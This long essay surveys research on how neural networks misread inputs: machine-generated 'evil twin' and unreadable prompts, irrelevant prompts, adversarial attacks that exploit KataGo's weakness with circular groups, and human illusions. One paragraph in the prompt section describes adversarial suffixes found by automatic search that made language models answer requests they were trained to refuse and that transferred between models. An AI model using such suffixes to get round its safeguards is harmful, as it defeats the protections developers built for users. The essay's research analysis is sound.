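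Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer within a tiny distance of each training photograph but gives no direct guidance about where "lion" should end and "race car" begin farther away. People still usually agreed about those pictures. This explanation is close to the unfamiliar-input reading, but adds that human learning somehow resolves cases that the network's training leaves unresolved.

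Classifiers might judge images more as people do if they learned what the members of each class look like, instead of only how to tell the classes apart. On handwritten digits and small photographs, classifiers trained this way have predicted human judgments better than ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether this training brings category boundaries closer to human ones for larger photographs and a thousand classes.

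## Machine-generated prompts that people cannot read

Language models also respond in regular ways to text that looks like nonsense to people. One example is an adversarial suffix, a string found by automatic search that changes a model's response when added to the end of a request. Researchers have used these suffixes to make models answer requests that developers had trained them to refuse, and some suffixes worked on more than one model. The same kind of search can find harmless prompts, which are easier to learn from because only the wording is strange.

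A glitch token makes a model fail at something a person finds easy, whereas a machine-generated prompt gets a sensible response from the model even though a person cannot understand it. The model may have its own language, with meanings that nobody taught it, which would strongly support the nonhuman-concepts reading. Or it may be responding to fragments of ordinary language that remain in the string.

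### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took an ordinary prompt, collected 100 of a model's responses to it, and searched for a different string that made those responses as probable as possible. They called the result an evil twin, because it does the same job as the original but people can't read it. They measured how far a prompt *p* is from the original *p*\* by averaging over the responses *r*:

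*d* = average of [log *P*(*r* | *p*\*) − log *P*(*r* | *p*)]

The distance is zero if each response has the same probability under both prompts. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the responses and asked it to guess the prompt.

One original was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3. The evil twin was "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", at a distance of only 4.4. With natural logarithms, this means that a typical response to the original is about 80 times less probable after the twin, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's perfectly clear question. (Responses are long, so small differences at each token multiply.)

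Another example from the paper suggests that the twin works because it preserves the request's content, not because the model prefers gibberish to English. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" and the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the twin keeps nearly everything in the request, while GPT-4's guess omits the number and adds a garden. It is therefore not so surprising that a list of exactly two methods is more probable after the twin. The most successful version of the search also started from GPT-4's guess, so some of the readable words may be left over from it.

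Evil twins often work on models other than the one they were made on. Melamed and colleagues made 100 of them on Vicuna-7B, gave them to other models, and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 3. All but one of the 14 models in the comparison got the top grade on more than half of the twins. This is hard to explain as an accident of what Vicuna's training left undetermined. But Google's Gemini Pro got the top grade on 75 twins and Vicuna itself on 71. If the twins were written in a code that the search had fitted to Vicuna, Vicuna should have had a clear advantage. A capable model that can make sense of garbled requests could well do better than Vicuna.

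### Questions about unreadable passages

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, made a bolder claim, that models can understand whole passages of such text. They searched for strings from which two small models could reconstruct a given passage. Here is most of one string:

`{};The\\\stock baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc. weekestig %}20% durch'`

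A little further on comes the name "GoldMine". The original was "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week."

Duan and colleagues then asked questions about the passages in plain English. One set of passages described things that do not exist, so that no model could answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. As a baseline they used the original words in shuffled order with symbols inserted, which was also where their search began. Five models that had played no part in the search, GPT-4o among them, gave these shares of correct answers:

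| Form of the passage | Invented facts, five models | Invented facts, GPT-4o | Arithmetic, five models | Arithmetic, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 98% | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Unreadable string | 80% | 88% | 54% | 53% |
| Shuffled words with symbols | 54% | 61% | 27% | 25% |

The 80% is less mysterious given the words that survive in the string. The word "increased" is missing, but a question such as "By how much did GoldMine's shares rise?" would supply its meaning, and 20% is the only percentage in the string. Duan and colleagues marked these answers by checking for an exact keyword.

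They included arithmetic because picking out keywords would not solve it. In one problem, "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The unreadable version keeps all three numbers and both animals but puts the 14 next to "starfish". The correct total number of arms is 7 × 5 + 14 = 49. A model that assigns 14 arms to each starfish and 5 to the seastar will answer 7 × 14 + 5 = 103. Accuracy on these problems fell much further, as one would expect if models recover the words more easily than the relations between them.

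It did not fall to the level of the shuffled words, however, which is the best evidence in the paper for something more than keywords. The shuffled passages contained every word of the original, so a model that only collected keywords should have done at least as well on them. On both tasks, the model did much worse. The search must have added something useful, perhaps a better local order or extra hints such as "GM".

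Duan and colleagues looked for the mechanism by removing one token at a time and measuring how much the model's final internal state changed. Removing tokens that also appeared in the natural version usually changed it more. They also found that the model's internal representation of an unreadable passage moved sharply towards that of the natural passage when the model reached the relevant words of the question. They concluded that models filter out noise, pick out keywords and use the question to work out how the keywords fit together. This conclusion is more modest than the paper's title suggests, because a passage in a real language should have meaning even without a question about it.

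Their training experiments have the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 good answers, each paired with an unreadable version of its instruction. A judge preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on the natural instructions 49.7% of the time, close to a tie. Models trained with random tokens in place of the instructions did clearly worse. This resembles the image experiment in which a network learned to recognise real animals from pictures that looked mislabelled. But the visible animal in those pictures pointed to the wrong answer, while the unreadable instructions still contain many of the right words.

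In another test, training on unreadable arithmetic problems raised accuracy on new ones to 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on ordinary problems. This suggests that the difficulty was partly due to a lack of training on this kind of text.

### Activity inside the network

A model might process a nonsense prompt and a sensible one differently even if it gives the same answer to both. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, looked for such differences in two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The models had to complete facts, for instance by naming the continent a place belongs to. The larger model gave more correct answers when the place name was followed by the nonsense prompt "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" than when it was followed by "belongs to the continent of".

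Across all the tasks, that model was right 46.1% of the time with machine-generated prompts made of ordinary tokens and 28.8% of the time with prompts written by people. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted only if the right word was the model's first choice among all 50,265 tokens, so a human prompt could fail because the model continued with "the". The nonsense prompt also names a continent, which is a fair hint about what sort of word should come next.

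Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which units became active in the layers where such models are thought to store facts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. The units most typical of machine-generated prompts tended to respond to fragments of code, odd characters and other text that is barely language. The researchers suggest that training accidentally produced a separate pathway for unnatural text. The same search on untrained copies of the network found almost no prompts that worked, so training was necessary.

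This is the most direct evidence for nonhuman processing, but prompts full of code fragments would activate units that respond to code even if those units did not affect the answer. The differences were also smaller in the larger model.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) tested whether the unusual activity matters. They studied 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small one they trained on children's stories. A simple classifier could usually distinguish an evil twin from its original using a few of the model's internal values. It did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from random ones, so it was apparently not just detecting nonsense. The researchers then set the most distinctive values to zero. If evil twins depended on a separate pathway, this should have damaged the response to them far more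 than the response to ordinary prompts, but in most layers the damage was about the same.

They also tracked the models' provisional predictions from layer to layer. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for an evil twin and its original started out similar, diverged in the middle layers, and converged sharply near the end. These models therefore process the two prompts differently, but the difference doesn't show that they have a separate pathway for nonsense.

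Tokens that are rare in the training data were more common in the twins than in the originals. Glitch tokens are also rare in training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that poorly trained tokens may give the search a stronger signal to follow.

### Last token, keywords and filler

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to explain these prompts without assuming a hidden language. The three researchers who had proposed the separate pathway, Kervadec, Francesca Franzon and Marco Baroni, all worked on it. The team took openings of sentences from Wikipedia, had the model Pythia-6.9B continue them, and searched for ten-token prompts that made it write exactly the same continuations. They found 208 such prompts and analyzed their parts.

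First they deleted tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. The search always returns ten tokens, even when fewer would do, so some are only filler. Much of what makes the prompts look alien had no effect on the continuation. Digits, punctuation and bits of code made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained.

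The last token was almost always necessary. It usually leads naturally into the output, as when a prompt containing "autoimmune" and "antibodies" ends in "they" and the model continues "attack the body's own tissues". Rakotonirina and colleagues found that most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in the model's training text, but the pair formed by the last token of the prompt and the first token of the output is about as common as pairs in natural text. Punctuation can matter in the same way. In the model trained on children's stories, one twin consisted of nineteen unconnected words and a full stop, and removing the full stop changed the output about six times as much as removing any of the words.

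Rakotonirina and colleagues classified the remaining tokens by replacing each one in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens. Some tokens, which they called keywords, had very few substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and those substitutes tended to be close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others, which they called fillers, could be replaced by dozens or hundreds of unrelated tokens without changing the continuation, but the position could not be left empty.

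Only about 3% of replacements changed a single word of the output, and those changes tended to make sense. For example, when "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix", the model called a city the largest in Canada instead of the largest in Arizona. We would expect this tendency if "Toronto" meant the same thing to the model in a nonsense prompt as it does elsewhere.

Natural text behaved in similar ways. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages without changing what the model wrote next. The comparison favours the natural text, which was about four times as long and so had more tokens that could be deleted, but 95% of the passages also had dispensable tokens among the last ten. The last token was again the most important. Largely the same cause therefore seems to be at work on ordinary inputs as on the strange ones.

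People could also pick out the tokens that mattered. Tokens that annotators marked as important had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But the annotators were the paper's four authors, and they could see the continuation. Knowing that the output is about the body attacking its own tissues makes it much easier to see that "autoimmune" matters. Showing that people can read the prompts would require outsiders to guess the output from the prompt alone.

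Rakotonirina and colleagues expected the tokens before the last one in a machine-generated prompt to work like keywords, in any order. But when they kept the last token in place and shuffled the others, the output's similarity to the original fell to 0.06, on a scale where 1 is identical. Shuffling every token gave a similarity of 0.03, which is only slightly lower. They suspect that shuffling breaks up short runs of tokens that belong together, including the pieces of single words. Natural prompts scored 0.03 and 0.02 respectively in the same two tests, so sensitivity to order is not specific to machine-generated prompts.

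The other awkward result comes from the original work on evil twins. Melamed and colleagues tested whether a twin is a few keywords surrounded by noise by replacing each token with a marker that stands for an unknown word. This usually changed the model's behaviour more in the twins than in the natural prompts, so few of the odd tokens were mere noise. Rakotonirina and colleagues got a milder result partly because they tried thousands of replacements for each token, not one. The marker itself may also have disturbed the model, but both kinds of prompt used the same marker, so the twins do seem more fragile.

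The amount of useless material also depends on the model. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 86% of the prompts for Pythia-12B but only 27% of those for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the one model in their study trained to follow instructions. The chatbots people use have also been trained this way, so the 73.2% figure is probably a poor guide to them.

### Why a search returns nonsense

A study from August 2026 explains the unreadable prompts by what the search leaves out. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, start from Bayes' rule:

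*P*(prompt | answer) ∝ *P*(answer | prompt) × *P*(prompt)

The usual search scores a prompt only by how probable it makes the answer, not by how probable the prompt is as a piece of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and hardly any of them are English. Suppose a sensible question gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and some nonsense string gives it 0.6. The search will select the nonsense string, even if the sensible question is 10³⁰ times more probable as text.

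Nando Tezoh and colleagues restored the second factor and drew prompts at random, with probability proportional to the product. On factual questions, with a small Llama model of about a billion parameters, their prompts were much more fluent than those from older methods and made the answers only slightly less probable than the original questions did. But when they added the factor to two older search methods that started from random tokens, the prompts were still unreadable. Their own method started from a fluent question, which probably helped a good deal.

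Machine-generated prompts may be unreadable more because of how people search for them than because of what models prefer. A search that never rewards readability will rarely produce readable prompts. This doesn't explain why a model responds to the nonsense at all.

### Readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task

In *Spurious Prompts*, published in May 2026, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues instead studied prompts that are readable English but irrelevant to the task. One language model wrote instructions about tone, persona or ritual. A filter rejected any that contained words connected with the task, such as "number", "equation" and "calculate" for mathematics, and the program kept and varied those that gave the best scores. The model being tested then received the surviving instruction together with an ordinary question.

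Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in the study, averaged 73.2% over seven sets of questions with these prompts. It averaged 68.0% with prompts that a program wrote to suit the task, and 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. Other irrelevant prompts made models favour the first option in multiple-choice questions or give even numbers as answers, often more reliably than direct instructions did.

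The success of irrelevant prompts looks like a serious problem for the deflationary account, because prompts without keywords should be useless if keywords explained everything. But the question itself contained all the keywords the model needed, and the irrelevant prompt only had to change how the model went about answering. Some ordinary prompts also did suspiciously badly. With one of them, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47% on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, on which a smaller model in the same study reached 89%. This suggests trouble with the form or length of the answers, which the irrelevant prompts may have avoided because they had to tell the model to answer directly. Batorski and colleagues had also asked for themes of primacy in the prompts that favoured the first option, so the content of those prompts was not entirely unrelated to their effect.

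Even so, a person who read one of these prompts would not guess what it does. Batorski and colleagues report that the effects are specific to a particular model and set of questions, which makes a shared hidden vocabulary unlikely. (One prompt did work about equally well on all seven sets with Qwen3.5-27B, which would fit a general effect on the form of its answers.)

### A hidden language or an extreme form of keyword reading?

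The idea that a model might have a secret language became popular in 2022, when Giannis Daras and Alex Dimakis found that gibberish text in pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 2 could be used as a prompt. "Apoploe vesrreaitais", for instance, produced birds. Melamed and colleagues recount that the philosopher Raphaël Millière pointed out the phrase's resemblance to Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. DALL-E 2 splits words into pieces, and the pieces that resemble these names may have been enough to produce birds.

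Most of the later evidence supports the same conclusion. The strings keep recognisable words, foreign equivalents and fragments. The substitutes that work for important tokens are usually related to them in meaning, and the model recovers more of a passage's meaning once it is given a question. A language with its own vocabulary would not need any of this. However, "keyword reading" is a little too simple an explanation, because shuffled keywords work badly. Models seem to process damaged text much as they process ordinary text, relying on the last token, content words and short runs that belong together, and the search seems to exploit this as far as possible.

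On that account, neither reading is quite right. The model shows the same habits when it continues a sentence from Wikipedia, so its response to these prompts is not an accident of what training left undetermined. The habits are not very alien either, since people can follow a telegram or a bad phone line, and many could probably work out the request from "aerate soil" and "ways". The model may differ from people mostly in how much damage to the text it tolerates and how heavily it relies on the last token.

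Researchers could test whether these prompts use a hidden language or depend on keywords by repeating the search without the keywords. They would exclude every word of the original prompt and the expected output from the vocabulary, along with fragments, translations and near-synonyms of those words, and fix the last token in advance. Melamed and colleagues limited one search to common English tokens, but that vocabulary still included the keywords. If there is a hidden language, the restricted search should still find strings that work on other models and keep their meaning inside a new request. If models depend on keywords, the search should mostly fail, or find strings that work on only one model, like the image perturbations that Nakkiran built to fool a single network.

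The experiment would also need human readers who had not seen the outputs, and a control in which people write lists of keywords and a program adds the same amount of noise. If models did as well with those lists as with the strings from the search, and the readers could understand both, there would be little need to explain the results by a hidden language.

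## Circular groups in computer Go

The rules of Go determine which stones come off the board, so no human has to judge what counts as an error. When KataGo loses a huge group that it could have saved, it has failed at the task its developers trained it to do.

### Liberties, eyes and races

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent occupies the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A move that leaves a group with a single liberty is an atari. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) explains that a player may leave an atari unanswered and give up the threatened stones if a move elsewhere is worth more.

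An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent cannot play there unless the move takes the group's last liberty. A group with one eye can therefore be captured once the opponent has filled its other liberties, but a group with two eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes with a single move. Sometimes two groups of opposite colours trap each other before either has two eyes. The players then race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with fewer liberties is usually captured.

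KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, and a few thousand visits per move make KataGo much stronger than any human player.

### A weak program that beats KataGo

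Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate its opponent. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's reply, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, and then won on a technicality of the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked early passes and trained a new adversary. This one gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, surrounds the ring from outside, and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring but plays elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before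 the adversary captures the ring.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. More search helps KataGo, but at ten million visits a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is a weak Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Its trick doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

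Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even 3.5% is high for such a weak player. One of the researchers pointed out on LessWrong that a person who won that often against the world's top player would rank in about the top 250, whereas this adversary loses to weak amateurs. Its wins also came from the same sort of ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, set up ring positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, and all three badly misjudged them. The adversary's win rates were therefore probably low because it was hard to steer an unfamiliar opponent into building a ring. Because these programs also share most features of their design and training, the transfer is only weak evidence of a shared concept.

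### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu proposed a mechanism in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from early 2023. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information mainly between neighbouring points. Information from the far end of a group had to travel from neighbour to neighbour through dozens of layers. An easy way for the network to count liberties would be to add each stone's own liberties to the total from one side and pass the sum to the other. If the total from the east is three and the stone has one liberty itself, the total passed to the west is four.

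Write ℓᵢ for the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and suppose that no two stones share a liberty. The report that stone *i* sends to its neighbour *j* is then

*m*(*i* → *j*) = ℓᵢ + Σ *m*(*k* → *i*), summed over the neighbours *k* of *i* other than *j*.

Stone *i*'s count for the whole group is ℓᵢ plus all the reports it receives. In a line of stones, or a branching group with no loops, information about each liberty reaches each stone by only one route, so the count is right. In a ring there are two routes, and a report that goes all the way round keeps circulating, so a stone can count the same liberty more than once.

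The following position illustrates this rule and was not recorded inside KataGo. X, A and B are black stones, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point. White's outer stones have liberties beyond the edge of the drawing.

```
O O O O O O O
O X X A X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X O
O X O O O X O
O X X B X X O
O O O . O O O
```

Black's sixteen stones form a ring with one liberty, the point below B. White's inner group also has one liberty, in the centre, so whoever moves first captures the other side's stones. Under the rule, B passes a count of one liberty in both directions around the ring. After eight steps both counts reach A, where they add up to 2. If the ring had two liberties, Black could play elsewhere, let White fill one, and then capture the inner group. Because it has only one, playing elsewhere loses all sixteen stones. If the counts keep circulating, A's total rises to 4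 after 24 steps.

KataGo would not make this particular mistake. Wu says that small rings cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are very common. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that the same fault probably affects how the network counts eyes, but often does no harm. Some eyes are false, meaning that the opponent can eventually destroy them by capturing part of the surrounding group. A large ring can make false eyes permanent by connecting the stones around them in both directions. The network may therefore miscount the eyes and still correctly predict that the group is alive.

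Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this was roughly what was happening. His best evidence comes from editing the positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group trapped, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay mostly outside it or next to the inner group. This is a good control because it removes only the closed loop and keeps the inner group and the race.

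Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison of the network's internal activity, using two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels differed sharply. A version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions differed from the original in the same channels. The network evidently treats a closed ring differently from a broken one, but this comparison doesn't show that it miscounts liberties, because a network that had simply learned to rate large rings as safe might produce the same pattern.

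Few researchers have since looked for the counting rule itself. One who studied the inner workings of Leela Zero wrote in the LessWrong discussion that she had not examined the ring attack, and that a group working on a related question about liberties had made little progress. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero, describes activity in a smaller Go network that closely matched what players would call territory, so Go networks can learn at least some concepts that people recognise.

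### Almost the concept of a liberty

The LessWrong post on which Wu commented argues for the nonhuman-concepts reading. Liberties, live groups and dead groups are fundamental to Go, and the post's author had been certain that any program as strong as KataGo would have learned them properly. Instead, KataGo seemed to have learned something that matches those concepts on ordinary boards but not on boards with circular groups. The author took this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners studying the same world will converge on the same concepts.

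One commenter made the argument more precise. According to the hypothesis, some concepts act as attractors, so a learner that comes close to one should end up learning it. The commenter argued that KataGo came extremely close to the concept of a liberty but did not learn it, even though Go should have been an easy case for convergence because it has very simple rules and few concepts.

Another reading from the same discussion is that the adversary and people may have converged on the concepts of live groups and races, since people can describe the attack in those terms and Pelrine could learn it from the adversary's games. This is weak evidence about the adversary, because people can describe almost any Go game in those terms.

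Wu replied that two simple concepts were available. One is the size of the set of empty points next to a group, which counts each point once. The other is the running sum in the formula above, with a correction for empty points that touch the group on several sides. The set is more elegant mathematically, but the running sum takes less memory because it doesn't require a record of which stones have already been counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to trace a network of connections and forget to record where it has been, which works only if the connections don't form a loop.

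The two concepts give different answers only when a group forms a large ring and isn't already safe for other reasons, which Wu thinks happens in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play it happens once every few years and is reported in the Go news. This is Goodman's problem again, but here there is a plausible reason why the learner acquired one concept rather than the other. Self-play produced so few large rings that it hardly distinguished the set from the running sum, so a slight difference in how easy they were to learn was enough to decide between them.

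If Wu is right, each reading is partly right. The program applies the faulty rule on every board, whereas the yellow pixel never affected an answer in training, and this supports the nonhuman-concepts reading. But the rule gives wrong answers only where training provided almost no examples, as the unfamiliar-input reading says. "Alien" also seems too strong a word for a shortcut that human programmers take by accident. Human experts have their own shortcuts too, as when a chess master sees a familiar solution and misses a better one.

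### Training against the attack

If KataGo failed only because it had seen too few rings, training on rings should fix the problem. Wu began to test this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

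In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued these attacks on later KataGo networks and tried two defences of their own.

One was a longer contest of nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved defender. During its training, the defender played 18% of its games against an adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every earlier adversary almost every time. The last adversary still won up to 90% of its games against the final defender, though its training used only about a quarter as much computing power as the defender's.

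The other defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which uses self-attention and so does not have to pass liberty counts from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play until it won two of three games against professionals.

| Program under attack | Attack | Search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
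| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | The same | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The transformer result counts against the convolution part of Wu's explanation. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, though it had never played one before. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. His counting rule could still be right, since a running sum may also be easier for a transformer to learn, but there is now less reason to expect it. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect that self-play is the cause. In self-play,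 a program faces only an opponent with its own strength and habits, so training gives it little incentive to explore positions that both sides avoid.

The type of network may still affect how bad the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers reduced an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. Tseng and colleagues note that this work used ring positions from the original attack. Their own defended programs also did well against existing attacks but lost to new ones.

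### Too few examples, or no general rule?

These results count against the claim that KataGo merely lacked examples. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but Tseng and colleagues say people find them all about equally easy to defend against. The defender in the nine-round contest had seen a great many games decided by a ring. Even so, Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". An amateur who knows that each liberty counts once can apply that rule to a ring of any size.

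Wu defended the unfamiliar-input explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the study, arguing that ring fights vary more than they appear to. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none; the group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled; and the ring may or may not be racing against another group outside it. These differences combine into a huge number of cases. Ordinary races are just as varied, and even professionals find some of them hard after a lifetime of study, but self-play produces ordinary races all the time. An adversary, by contrast, finds one or two kinds of ring fight that work and keeps using them, so the defender sees many examples of very few kinds.

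The win rates also understate how much the defenders learned. A program could judge 99 ring positions in 100 correctly and still lose most of its games to an opponent that has learned to set up the one it misjudges. The training does seem to have taught the defenders something. Attacks on them generally needed more computing power, and a separately trained adversary that did well against the nine-round defender at 512 visits hardly ever won at 4,096. Two months after he added the ring positions, Wu reported that KataGo's judgement of many rings had changed dramatically and was still improving, though some kinds were harder for it to learn.

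If the training had replaced the running sum with a correct count, KataGo should have improved on all kinds of ring at about the same time. Its uneven progress suggests that it instead learned them a few at a time. That would differ from the method of an amateur who applies one rule everywhere, but it does not establish that KataGo has an alien concept, because a learner that started with roughly the human concept and needed many corrections might look the same. The comparison with amateurs is also a little unfair, because a person comes to Go already knowing what a loop is and can have the danger explained in a sentence, whereas KataGo has only ever seen Go boards.

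None of these experiments shows whether KataGo learned *ordinary* races case by case. If it did, its method differs from ours even where it plays better than we do, and the ring attack would be a symptom of that difference. Comparing the network's activity across many kinds of ordinary race would be more useful here than testing another adversary.

### A gift of two stones

The attack that beat KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits relies on the "superko" rule, not on a circular group. The rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. Superko blocks that move, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

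Wu found that the network's direct outputs for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. The rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe and never learned the exception. The network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids, so it had the relevant information but very little chance to learn that it mattered here.

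This case supports the unfamiliar-input reading more clearly than the rings do. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so a little more search usually finds it. But Tseng and colleagues point out that the mistake is still odd, because giving away the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the superko rule.

### Meaningless stones on ordinary boards

Both attacks steer the game into rare positions. The closest equivalent in Go to the altered panda comes from Lan, Zhang and colleagues (*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, 2022), who instead took positions from ordinary games and added one or two stones that should make no difference.

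Since every stone is visible, they could not define a harmless change as one too small to notice. They used a strong program with 800 simulations per move as an examiner. If *V*(*s*) is its estimate of the chance of winning from position *s*, an altered position *s*′ was acceptable only if

|*V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*′)| ≤ η,

where η is a small threshold. When they added two stones, each also had to be about as useless as passing. They placed the stones inside territory that already belonged to one player, where people can easily see that they are pointless. The attack succeeded if the program under test had played well in the original position but now chose a move that the examiner rated as much worse.

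In one example, KataGo with 50 simulations originally chose the right move, which killed a large white group. After Lan and colleagues added two irrelevant stones at the edge of the board, it saved four of its own stones instead. With two added stones, they found at least one such mistake in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games they tested on KataGo with 50 simulations, and in over 90% when they tested networks without search. These percentages count games rather than positions, and the attack could search each game for the position where the program was most vulnerable. Amateurs agreed that the move was obviously inferior in 90% of the examples they checked.

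So rare shapes on the board are not the only source of trouble. But Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are less ordinary than they look. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, so the added stones imply that KataGo has just made a pointless move, which a strong player would hardly ever do in self-play. The history may therefore be unfamiliar even on a familiar board. Repeating the test with the same stones but a plausible history would show whether the board or the history matters. The attack also becomes harder as the program searches more, and 50 simulations is a very small search compared with the ten million visits at which the original ring attack still won most of its games.

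### KataGo in 2026

Volunteers have continued to train KataGo. Its public training log records a very strong new network in April 2026 and more than 95 million self-play games by July. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo released transformer networks in August and that the analysis service adopted them immediately. The service reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

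There is nothing about circular groups in the log or in AI Sensei's announcement, and the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. There appears to be no published attack on the 2026 networks, so nobody can yet say that the problem is fixed. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost 78% of its games to a ring attack, so the change of design does not by itself show that the weakness is gone. However, that transformer was weaker than KataGo, and they did not rule out that a much deeper one would learn to recognize the ring.

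## Human errors proposed as counterparts

People also make systematic mistakes, some of which look as foolish as a Go program losing a ring of stones. Equally odd errors can have unrelated causes, so a human error should count as a counterpart to a machine's only if its cause is similar, such as a rule that works on ordinary inputs but fails on an unusual one.

### Illusions as useful assumptions

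In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length. One has an arrowhead at each end, and the other has fins that spread outwards like the feathers of an arrow. The line with the spread fins looks longer. In the 1960s the psychologist Richard Gregory explained this by the way people judge size in depth. Spread fins resemble the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the floor and ceiling, and arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building. For a small object,

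real length ≈ distance × visual angle (in radians).

If two edges cover the same visual angle, and one is 2 metres away and the other 3, the farther edge is 1.5 times as long. A visual system that allows for distance therefore judges length correctly in rooms and streets, but it misjudges lines drawn on paper, where both are equally far away.

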